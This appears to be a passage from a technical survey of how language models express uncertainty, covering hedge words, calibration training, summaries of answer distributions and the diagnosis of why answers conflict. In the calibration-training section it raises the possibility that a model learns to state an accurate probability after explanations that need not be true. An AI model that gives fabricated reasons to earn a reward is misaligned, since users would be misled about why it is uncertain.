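These scores depend on how people interpret hedges. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but always at the same level of confidence, and users could then learn what that level is. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether models do this, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each hedge, the researchers averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it, then used this average to predict the model's confidence when the same hedge appeared in other answers.

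The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within one dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what "I think" means in its answers to one kind of question would be misled on another.

Average confidence also differed little from one hedge to another. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% of their mean, so "probably" and "possibly" would have been almost interchangeable. The model may have been confident throughout, though the researchers note that its confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. That doesn't rule out the possibility, because the range can be that wide even if nearly all the answers are close to 1.

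Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences without a hedge. Users of such a model can learn something from whether it hedges, but rather less from which hedge it uses.

### Hesitation in reasoning models

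Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps before their final answer, and these steps often contain hesitation and self-correction. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the hesitation reflects the models' confidence. The study evaluated seven models on five datasets covering competition mathematics, science, law, multi-step puzzles and expert-level questions. Its score, cMFG\*, covers only the range of confidence that a model actually uses, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 above.

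Two models allowed a direct comparison because each had an ordinary version and one with extra training on two million reasoning traces. The table gives results on graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated from the models' hidden states and token probabilities.

| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
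| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Reasoning training made the wording far more hesitant while confidence rose slightly. One possible reason is that the model has learned to use a phrase of doubt in the middle of a calculation to start a check, as a step in solving the problem. The scores are averages over intermediate steps, so they do not show whether the final answers were faithful. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite two studies that found reasoning models better at expressing confidence, so the effect of reasoning training is still in dispute.

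Whether a hedge seems faithful or arbitrary can also depend on how confidence is measured. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling. Gani and colleagues also tried a prompt that had made ordinary models more faithful, but it barely changed the reasoning models' average score.

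### What "very likely" stands for

Even a model with a consistent vocabulary would need readers who interpret it as intended. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people assign to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each phrase. They also prompted language models to hedge their answers and fitted a second set of values, this time choosing the numbers that best predicted whether each model's answers were correct. If every answer contained a single phrase, the fitted value would be roughly the share of correct answers among those with that phrase. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions:

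| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The second column comes from how accurate GPT-4o was when it used each phrase. The researchers interpret the differences as a gap between what the phrases mean to people and to the model, but nobody asked the model what probability it would read into "very likely". The table is better evidence that the model is poorly calibrated than that it gives the phrases different meanings. Some values probably also rest on very few answers, since the researchers fitted them on 300 questions per dataset and a value of exactly zero for "likely" would be strange in a large sample.

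On school mathematics problems, the probabilities people attach to phrases like "very likely" separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. The fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6. A developer could use the fitted values to decide which answers to check, but a user who sees "very likely" would still assume about an 85% chance that the answer is right.

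Averages also hide how much people disagree. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%. The stakes also affect how people interpret the word. When a doctor calls a condition "possible", people think it is more likely if the condition is deafness than if it is insomnia, even when both are equally common.

### The climate panel's convention

Climate scientists faced the same problem long before chatbots and tried to solve it by agreeing on definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and hundreds of its statements are uncertain to some degree. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set fixed meanings for seven phrases.

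| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Defining hedges for writers does not ensure that readers interpret them the same way. The averages that Duan and colleagues collected, 85.3% for "very likely" and 65.5% for "likely", are both slightly below the panel's lower limits.

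The guidance has a second scale, called confidence, which has no counterpart in ordinary hedges. The writers of a chapter rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that these levels are not probabilities. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the writers report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. They should give a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and they should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

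The text must also contain a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each important finding. Readers can then see whether a statement is cautious because there are few studies or because the studies contradict each other.

The same two ratings show a weakness in intrinsic confidence. If a chatbot learned a singer's birth year from one mistaken web page and repeats it in every sample, its intrinsic confidence is 1, even though its only evidence is that page. Under the IPCC's convention, a writer would have to report "limited evidence, high agreement", which would at least prompt a careful reader to look for another source.

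### Training a model to state calibrated numbers

Some training methods start from the spread of a model's answers and then adjust for how often the model is right. For example, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 18,000 factual questions in three stages.

1. Measure the spread of the answers. They sample several answers to each question, convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and put the similarities between all pairs into a matrix. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the normalised matrix they compute the von Neumann entropy, $S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$. If all the answers mean the same, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If half of them give one answer and half give a completely dissimilar one, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is about 0.69.
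2. Turn the entropy into a probability. An entropy of 0.69 does not tell anyone how often the model is wrong. Using questions with known answers, the researchers fit a curve $u_{\text{cal}} = \sigma(aS + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result estimates the probability of an error.
3. Reward accurate statements. The model receives a question and its own earlier answer, writes one or two sentences on why the answer might be right or wrong, and then states a probability of error $u$. Its reward is $1 - \max(0.05,\, |u - u_{\text{cal}}|)$, so a statement within five percentage points of the target earns the full amount.

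The researchers compared this with a common alternative, which rewards the model according to whether each answer was right or wrong (the Brier score). They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability of error and the actual share of errors. The mathematics questions tested transfer, because training had not included any.

| Method | Calibration error, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
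|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| No training, reflection first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Trained on right or wrong | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Trained on entropy | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

Calibration improved greatly, and this carried over to mathematics, but the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less there. An AUROC of 0.67 means that in a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model stated more doubt about the right one. The trained model generates only one short extra passage per answer, whereas computing the entropy requires many samples. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, so how well the method works on larger models is still unknown.

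The reward depends only on the number, although the sentences the model writes before it look like an explanation of its uncertainty. The researchers suggest that rewarding the number indirectly encourages useful reasoning, but they did not check whether the reasons were true. A model could learn to state an accurate number, such as 30%, after any plausible remark about why the answer might be wrong.

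### The case for hedges and their limit

A hedge takes only a few words, fits into normal conversation and can apply to one date or one line of code in a long answer. It also lets a model share information that it would otherwise have to withhold. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its errors to 5% by refusing to answer when in doubt, it would have to give up 52% of its correct answers. By hedging when in doubt instead, it could keep them all.

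Newer models still leave many errors unmarked. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises results from the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic. On a set of difficult factual questions, without web search, the model was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% incorrect. It was unsure on only about a third of the questions it did not get right. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was correct on 41%, so the newer model knows more, but the results do not measure whether its expressions of doubt match how much its answers vary.

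A perfectly calibrated hedge still does not explain why a model is uncertain. A chatbot that added "probably" to exactly the answers that are right 70% of the time would use the same word for an ambiguous question and for a fact it had not learned properly. Yona and colleagues therefore want the wording to depend on the cause, with "It depends on what you meant by X" for an ambiguous question and "I do not recall X" for missing knowledge. To choose the right wording, a model would have to identify the source of its uncertainty, which they list as an open problem.

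## Describing every answer a language model considers possible

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) argue that one sentence can describe a model's whole answer distribution, including how likely each answer is and the details that go with it. For the question about France's main city, the sentence might be "Most likely Paris, but it could be Toulouse or Marseille." The paper is the latest version of the 2025 study that the question comes from.

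Two research groups had already trained models to write sentences like this in 2024. Xu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, had GPT-4 summarise them and trained the model to write the summary directly. Yang and colleagues trained a model to mark which facts in its answer it was unsure of. Both groups used another language model to grade the results. Kirchhof and colleagues found such grades too coarse, so they first developed a better measure.

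### What a perfect summary preserves

Suppose we ask a model the same question 50 times, summarise the answers and then ask once more. A perfect summary would let its reader estimate the probability of each possible new answer as accurately as someone who had read all 50 answers. A summary that omitted Marseille would lead the reader to underestimate how likely that answer is, and one that added Orléans would lead the reader to expect an answer the model never gives.

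Let $A$ be the sampled answers, $S$ the summary and $B$ the new answer. The mutual information $I(X;B)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the entropy of $B$. The summary is ideal if

$$I(A;B) = I(S;B)$$

The summary depends only on the samples, so it cannot contain more information about $B$ than they do. The two sides are equal exactly when $p(B \mid A) = p(B \mid S)$, meaning that the samples and the summary give the same prediction of $B$.

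There are far too many possible sentences to compare all their probabilities, so the researchers compare predictions of single words. They hide word $B_i$ of the new answer and keep the other words, $B_{-i}$. They prove that a summary is ideal exactly when, for every position $i$,

$$p(B_i \mid A, B_{-i}) = p(B_i \mid S, B_{-i})$$

If the samples and the summary lead to the same prediction for whole sentences, they also lead to the same prediction for a missing word. The converse holds because replacing one word at a time can turn any sentence into any other of the same length. The missing-word predictions determine how much each replacement changes the sentence's probability, and therefore the ratio between the probabilities of any two sentences. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these ratios determine the probabilities themselves. The proof assumes that every sentence has a probability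 above zero, which is reasonable for language models.

### Following one masked word

A second language model, the judge, predicts the hidden words. In one example, the question is who Australia's first prime minister was. The summary gives Edmund Barton with 70% confidence and lists Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as other possibilities. A new answer names Edmund Barton, and the program hides his surname. The judge predicts the hidden surname twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers.

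| Missing word | Probability given the summary | Probability given the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Barton | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Deakin | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The distance between the two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is about 0.10 here. The summary gives Deakin slightly too much weight, but he belongs in it. Although Australia never had a prime minister with that name (Alfred Deakin was the second), the model sometimes gives this answer, and a faithful summary has to include the model's mistakes.

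The SelfReflect score is the average distance over many questions, new answers and hidden words:

$$m = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_w \Big|\,p_J(w \mid q, S, B_{-i}) - p_J(w \mid q, A, B_{-i})\Big|\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question and $p_J(w \mid \dots)$ is the judge's probability for the word $w$. The researchers first flatten the judge's predictions, because otherwise a synonym of the hidden word would get almost no weight. They also skip common words such as "the". A full evaluation uses 50 samples and 50 new answers for each of 1,000 questions per dataset.

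Lower scores are better, and the paper multiplies them by 1,000. A small example gives a sense of the scale. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics, a model named Wilhelm Röntgen in four of seven samples, Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman in two, and Henri Becquerel in one. Four summaries of these answers scored as follows:

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 102 |
| Most likely Becquerel, with the others as alternatives | 92 |
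| Most likely Röntgen, with the others as alternatives | 84 |
| The same, plus Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 78 |

The order is sensible, but mentioning X-rays raised the score by 6 points, almost as much as the 8 points gained by putting the right name first. The score therefore measures how much of the answers' content a summary preserves, including details unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

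### Testing the score

To test the score, the researchers had Qwen2.5 7B answer 3,000 factual questions 50 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote a good summary of each set of answers, a bad one with key facts changed, and an almost-good one that was accurate but left out some possibilities or details. The table shows how often two methods ranked the better summary higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

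| Comparison | SelfReflect | Grade from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Good or almost good | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| Likelihoods in words, or options joined by "or" | 72.8% | 34.6% |
| Likelihoods as percentages, or options joined by "or" | 80.1% | 35.1% |

Grading by a language model catches false statements well enough but is useless for catching omissions. SelfReflect is much better at catching omissions, though it is less reliable at judging whether a summary states which options are more likely. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers, without hiding words, should in theory work equally well, but in tests it scored the good summary above the almost-good one only 34% of the time.

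Human raters then compared pairs of summaries for 200 trivia questions, with five raters per pair. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.690 between SelfReflect and the majority of raters, and 0.723 between individual raters, so SelfReflect agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors SelfReflect, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's opinion.

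### Asking the model, or sampling it first

Kirchhof and colleagues used this score to test 20 open models on three collections of factual questions. The baseline was the model's plain answer. They also asked each model directly for a summary of all the answers it considered possible, with or without step-by-step reasoning. In a procedure called sample-and-summarise, they sampled 10 or 20 answers, pasted them into the prompt and had the same model summarise them. The table gives the scores of five models.

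| Model | Plain answer | Direct request | Reasoning, then summary | 10 samples, then summary | 20 samples, then summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

With 20 samples, sample-and-summarise beat the plain answer for 19 of the 20 models and tied with it for the smallest model. Direct requests usually made the score worse. Among the 16 models without special reasoning training, only three improved on the plain answer with them by more than a rounding error, and none by more than two points.

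Differences of a few points look small, but the score is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how well people do. When people summarised Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers, their summaries scored 90, and the model's own summaries of its samples scored 88 on the same questions. The differences are also small partly because the plain answer is already an ideal summary whenever the model always gives the same answer. On TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5 72B did this for 85% of questions, using 20 samples improved its score only from 87 to 83. On the harder SimpleQA, where it did so for 18%, the score improved from 95 to 87.

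The other four models had special reasoning training, and they also did worse when they reasoned before writing a summary. For two of them, the researchers couldn't switch off the reasoning when collecting the sampled answers, so they took the samples from Qwen2.5 32B, and the two models were in effect describing a related model's answers. Only Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B were tested on their own answers, and their scores worsened by only one and three points. Those answers were sampled with reasoning switched off, and reasoning may change which answers a model would give.

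In a different experiment, reported in *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that forcing DeepSeek R1-32B to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more informative. They suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore its own answer distribution. The two findings are compatible, because a model can get better at estimating whether one answer is right while still listing the wrong alternatives.

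### Alternatives the model would never give

To see what goes wrong, the researchers looked at the summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted 500 questions from each dataset by whether the sampled answers agreed and whether the summary gave more than one option.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
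| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

In 36% of questions, the summary offered alternatives even though the samples agreed. For example, all ten samples printed in the paper dated the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition to 1988, but the summary added that it might have been 1986. The plain answer, by contrast, always gives one option, so it omits the alternatives in the 46% of questions where the samples differ.

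The model listed several options for 85% of the questions where its samples differed and 67% of those where they agreed, so Kirchhof and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they conclude that it lists alternatives almost regardless of whether its answers vary. The 39% in the table also includes summaries that list the wrong alternatives. For example, when asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model gave dates between 1616 and 1886 in the ten printed samples, none of them in 1679. Its summary offered two dates, both in 1679, and attributed one to "some sources".

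Even an unfaithful list with invented alternatives may help a user who wants leads to check. The correct answer appeared in 71% of plain answers, 74% of summaries written after reasoning and 76% of summaries based on samples, as counted by a language model. However, any list that names more options is more likely to include the right one.

### Training a model to list its answers

Across the 16 models without special reasoning training, a plain answer took 1.6 seconds on average, while a summary took 3.7 seconds with 10 samples and 4.5 seconds with 20. To avoid this delay, Kirchhof and colleagues tried to train Qwen3 8B to write the summaries without sampling, using 10,000 summaries from sample-and-summarise as examples. After 20 passes through examples from Natural Questions, its score on those questions had improved from 93 to 87. On new questions from the same collection it improved only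 from 94 to 93, and on TriviaQA it worsened from 95 to 98. The model had apparently memorised individual summaries. Training it to prefer summaries over plain answers did not work consistently either.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, had more success with a different goal. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to list $K$ different answers $a_i$, each with a confidence $q_i$. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

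$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

The first sum rewards the model for listing correct answers, and the second penalises inaccurate confidences. For one patient, the model listed tuberculosis (confidence 0.40), pneumonia (0.30) and bronchitis (0.30). If only tuberculosis and pneumonia counted as plausible diagnoses, the reward would be $2 - 0.31 = 1.69$.

On medical cases, 77% of the diagnoses the model listed were correct, and listing them took 510 tokens. Three separate samples from a model trained to give one diagnosis with a confidence were correct 65% of the time and took 1,378 tokens. However, the listing model's first choice was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-diagnosis model.

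The confidences were well calibrated on the medical cases but not on questions whose supporting text the researchers had partly or wholly removed. On those questions, the model's confidences tended to add up to 1, although its lists contained the correct answer less than 30% of the time. Adding a "None of the above" option, as a prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) does, could let the model assign some confidence to the possibility that every answer it named is wrong.

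Puri and colleagues reward correct lists, whether or not they match the answers the model would give if sampled. A model could earn the reward by learning which diagnoses doctors usually consider together. That would be useful to a clinician, but the list would not necessarily reflect the model's own uncertainty, and the researchers did not test whether it did.

Other work trains models so that descriptions of their behaviour match what they do. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) rewards a model for correctly answering questions about its own behaviour, using its behaviour before training as the answer key. The key can become outdated because training may change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains a model so that its samples match a distribution stated in the prompt.

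### Long lists and missing reasons

When a model gives many different answers, a faithful summary of them can become unwieldy. Qwen2.5 72B was asked which company announced in 2002 that it would move production from Malmesbury in England to Malaysia. Its summary of 50 sampled answers listed Smiths Aerospace as the most likely, followed by British Aerospace, Dyson and four others. A reader could easily miss the correct answer, Dyson, in such a list. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that a model could instead answer that the company was a large British technology firm and add that it is not sure which one.

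The SelfReflect score does not penalize long lists. A summary that listed all 50 samples would probably get an excellent score, so the researchers recommend reporting summary length alongside the score. Their own method did not rely much on this weakness. On TriviaQA, raising the number of samples from 50 to 100 lengthened the average summary only from 124 to 138 characters and left the score at 82.

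Even a short and faithful summary leaves out the reason for the uncertainty. Qwen2.5 72B was asked which A-road (a British main road) passes through both Preston and Harrogate, and it answered the A65 in seven of ten samples and the A59 in three. From the summary "Most likely the A65, but it could be the A59", a driver would know which two roads to look up, and a map would show that the A59 is correct. The driver still wouldn't know whether the model had learned from contradictory sources or had confused two roads in the same part of England. To find out, one would have to examine how the sampled answers conflict.

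## Inferring the cause of uncertainty from conflicting answers

A language model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 may name Robert Borden in some samples and Arthur Meighen in others. Some answers add that Borden served until July, and others that Meighen took office in July. The model evidently has information about the handover, and its answers differ because the question covers a whole year. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that conflicting answers contain clues to why they conflict. Its method has a second model read the answers and diagnose why they differ, whereas a summary of the samples would just list both men.

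### From ten answers to a diagnosis

The method has four steps.

1. Sample ten answers to a question and compute the entropy of their frequencies.
2. Keep the question only if the entropy is above 0.89 bits. A 7–3 split between two answers (0.88 bits) just misses this threshold, and a 6–4 split (0.97 bits) passes it.
3. Give the question and all ten answers to a second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini. The prompt attributes the answers to a person called Tom, because earlier research suggests that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. The second model decides whether the answers vary because the question is unclear (question ambiguity), because Tom lacks knowledge (a knowledge gap), or both.
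4. If the label is "knowledge gap" or "both", ask the second model for the one fact or concept that would resolve the disagreement.

In one example, a multiple-choice question is about which energy transformations occur in a battery-operated flashlight. Five answers were "electrical, chemical, light" and five were "chemical, electrical, light". The second model identified that the first group treated the battery as a source of electrical energy, and it named the missing fact that a battery stores chemical energy. This output is an uncertainty explanation in the strict sense, and the fact it names would settle the question.

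The second model has to read the answers because counting them reveals very little about the cause. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) used AmbigQA, a collection of real Google queries that people have labelled as ambiguous or not, and sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B. The entropy of the answers and the number of distinct answers both predicted the human labels poorly, each with an AUROC of 0.54.

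But the wording can also mislead. When a model was asked to name the actor who played Tony in the British sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, its ten answers named five actors and gave Tony four different surnames. The second model chose "both", partly because the question does not specify which Tony it means. But if the first model invented the surnames, the apparent ambiguity came from its lack of knowledge.

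### Testing the labels by clarifying the question

To check the second model's labels, Nan and colleagues had a model add missing details, such as a place or a year, to any question that needed them, and then sampled ten new answers. Clarification should greatly reduce the uncertainty if ambiguity caused it. The table shows how far the average entropy fell, including on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They did not compare the labels with AmbigQA's, which they consider subjective. A question that people find ambiguous also may not make a model uncertain.

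| Model and questions | Question ambiguity | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, AmbigQA | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama3-8B, OpenBookQA | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenBookQA | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

Every row shows the expected order, but the labels are not well separated. For Llama3-8B on AmbigQA, entropy fell about two-thirds as much for knowledge-gap questions as for ambiguous ones. In the last row, the difference is only four percentage points.

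Clarifying a question should not supply a fact that the model lacks, so the improvement in the last column needs another explanation. The second model may have mislabelled some questions, or the rewriting may have added helpful facts. Selection probably also contributed. The researchers kept only questions whose first ten answers happened to vary widely, so ten new answers to the same unclarified question would vary less on average. They could have measured this effect by asking the original questions again, but they report no such control. They also do not report how many questions received each label. The evidence for the method is therefore the gap between the columns, which is 13 points in the first row and shrank to 6 when Llama3-8B diagnosed its own answers.

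### Testing the missing facts by supplying them

The second test used physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Nan and colleagues assumed that these questions were clear and skipped the labelling step. For each high-entropy question, the second model named a missing concept, and a web-search tool retrieved a short passage about it. The researchers put the passage before the question and sampled ten new answers.

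| Model | Physics, before | Physics, after | Chemistry, before | Chemistry, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.6% | 72.2% | 37.0% | 74.1% |
| o1-mini | 50.0% | 70.8% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.4% | 43.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 28.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 35.9% |

The paper does not state how many questions each row covers, but the percentages suggest small numbers. GPT-4o's physics results would fit 54 questions, with 16 correct before and 39 after. The chemistry results of o1-mini would fit 23 questions, with 12 correct before and 13 after, so its gain may be a single question.

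GPT-4o's improvement is too large to dismiss as luck, but it does not show that the diagnosis was right. Nan and colleagues report no comparison with an unrelated passage or a general one on the same subject, so we can't tell whether the model needed the specific concept or would have benefited from any relevant text. The source of the passages did matter. When o1-mini wrote them instead, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 50.0% in physics and from 34.9% to 35.3% in chemistry.

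One of the paper's successes shows why this matters. Asked how far away the Andromeda Galaxy is, a model answered 2.1 million light years five times, 2.5 million three times and 1.7 million twice. The second model attributed the disagreement to a gap in knowledge of "Astronomical Distance Measurement Techniques". The model then received a passage on the subject. The shortened version printed in the paper describes seven techniques but does not give the distance to Andromeda. With the passage, the model gave the correct answer, 2.5 million, all ten times. However, five of these answers derived the figure from the galaxy's redshift, which is impossible because Andromeda is moving towards us. The passage helped the model choose the right number but did not give it a correct understanding of how to measure the distance.

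Nan and colleagues also checked 20 physics and 20 chemistry questions by hand. Even with the passages, the model got 12 of the physics questions and 11 of the chemistry questions wrong, usually because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations. One question asked for the acidity of a mixture of an acid and an alkali, and the second model diagnosed a gap in stoichiometry, the calculation of quantities in a reaction. But one of the original answers had the correct amount of surplus acid and a concentration ten times too high. Nan and colleagues argue that a diagnosis can be right even if the passage fails to correct the answer. However, "calculation error", which is not one of the three labels, would have been a better diagnosis for that acidity answer.

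### Varying the question instead of reading the answers

An older method measures ambiguity without asking a model for its opinion of the answers. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, start with a question such as "Who is the president of this country?" A language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and the target model answers each clarified version several times. If $q_k$ is the answer distribution for clarification $k$, and $\bar q$ is the average over all $K$ clarifications, then

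$$\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{disagreement between clarifications}}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(q_k)}_{\text{what clarifying leaves}}$$

This has the same form as the formula for ensembles, but the question varies instead of the model, so disagreement counts as aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose there are two clarifications, one for the US and one for France. If the model always gives one name for the US and another for France, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from ambiguity. If it gives each of those two names half the time, whichever country the question specifies, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from ambiguity.

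Hou and colleagues used this score to detect ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 from AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers. The AUROC was 0.72 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.90 with those from the dataset, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary entropy of the answers. Detection therefore depends heavily on the quality of the clarifications, and writing them takes knowledge. The AmbigQA paper notes that many of the dataset's ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

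Unlike the method of Nan and colleagues, which relies on a second model's reading, this one relies on an experiment. However, it needs more samples and cannot identify a missing fact. Its second term also reflects more than missing knowledge. A request to name a desert animal has many right answers, so the answers would vary even if the request were perfectly clear and the model knew all about deserts.

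In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of varying one thing at a time. They compute three entropies and attribute each to a different cause: entropy over answers to five paraphrases of a question to input ambiguity, entropy over answers from five slightly retrained versions of the model to knowledge gaps, and entropy over repeated random samples to the random choice of tokens.

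The scores don't always measure what their names suggest. On trivia questions, the knowledge-gap score predicted the errors of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), perhaps because all five versions shared the original model's gaps. The ambiguity score can also be misleading, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time the wording changes. The score was 0.72 for a question about which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US on 10 December 1993, although an exact date leaves little room for ambiguity.

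### When the diagnosis is a guess

The second model in Nan and colleagues' method could write a plausible diagnosis without using the ten answers. It could recognize from the question alone that "in 1920" covers a whole year, and it could draw on general knowledge that people often misunderstand batteries. One could test this by giving it only the question, or by substituting answers from a different model. If its labels stayed the same, they would reflect the second model's assessment of the question rather than the first model's uncertainty. Nan and colleagues do not report such a test.

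Models can misdiagnose the cause of their own uncertainty. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and let them answer, declare the question flawed or declare it beyond their abilities. A model was right to call a question flawed if it was unanswerable, and to call it beyond its abilities if it was answerable but the model failed on it. The F1 score for each type, at most 100, combines how many such cases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for flawed questions but only 29 for its own limits, and GPT-4o scored 78 and 67.

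The scores for a model's own limits include cases where it was confidently wrong, so they do not measure misdiagnosis alone. But when the researchers read the errors, they found misdiagnoses in both directions. One question asked which phrase someone had removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that did not know it often called the question "vague".

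Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. On hard mathematics, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 85 for recognising its own limits, while the reasoning version scored 0. Ren and colleagues suggest that models optimised for reasoning may be more likely to assume that a solution exists, and so to attribute a failure to find one to the question. Targeted training can partly correct this. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct diagnoses on mathematics problems also raised its score for recognising its own limits on factual questions from 36 to 54.

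### Questions with a known source of uncertainty

To tell a correct diagnosis from a fluent guess, researchers need questions whose source of uncertainty they already know. Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built such a dataset from 539 questions, each in three versions:

- A version with one right answer, where any uncertainty should come from the model's lack of knowledge.
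- A version with several right answers that asks for only one, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- A version without a crucial detail, which nobody can answer without asking for clarification. "When was that building constructed?" is an example of the type.

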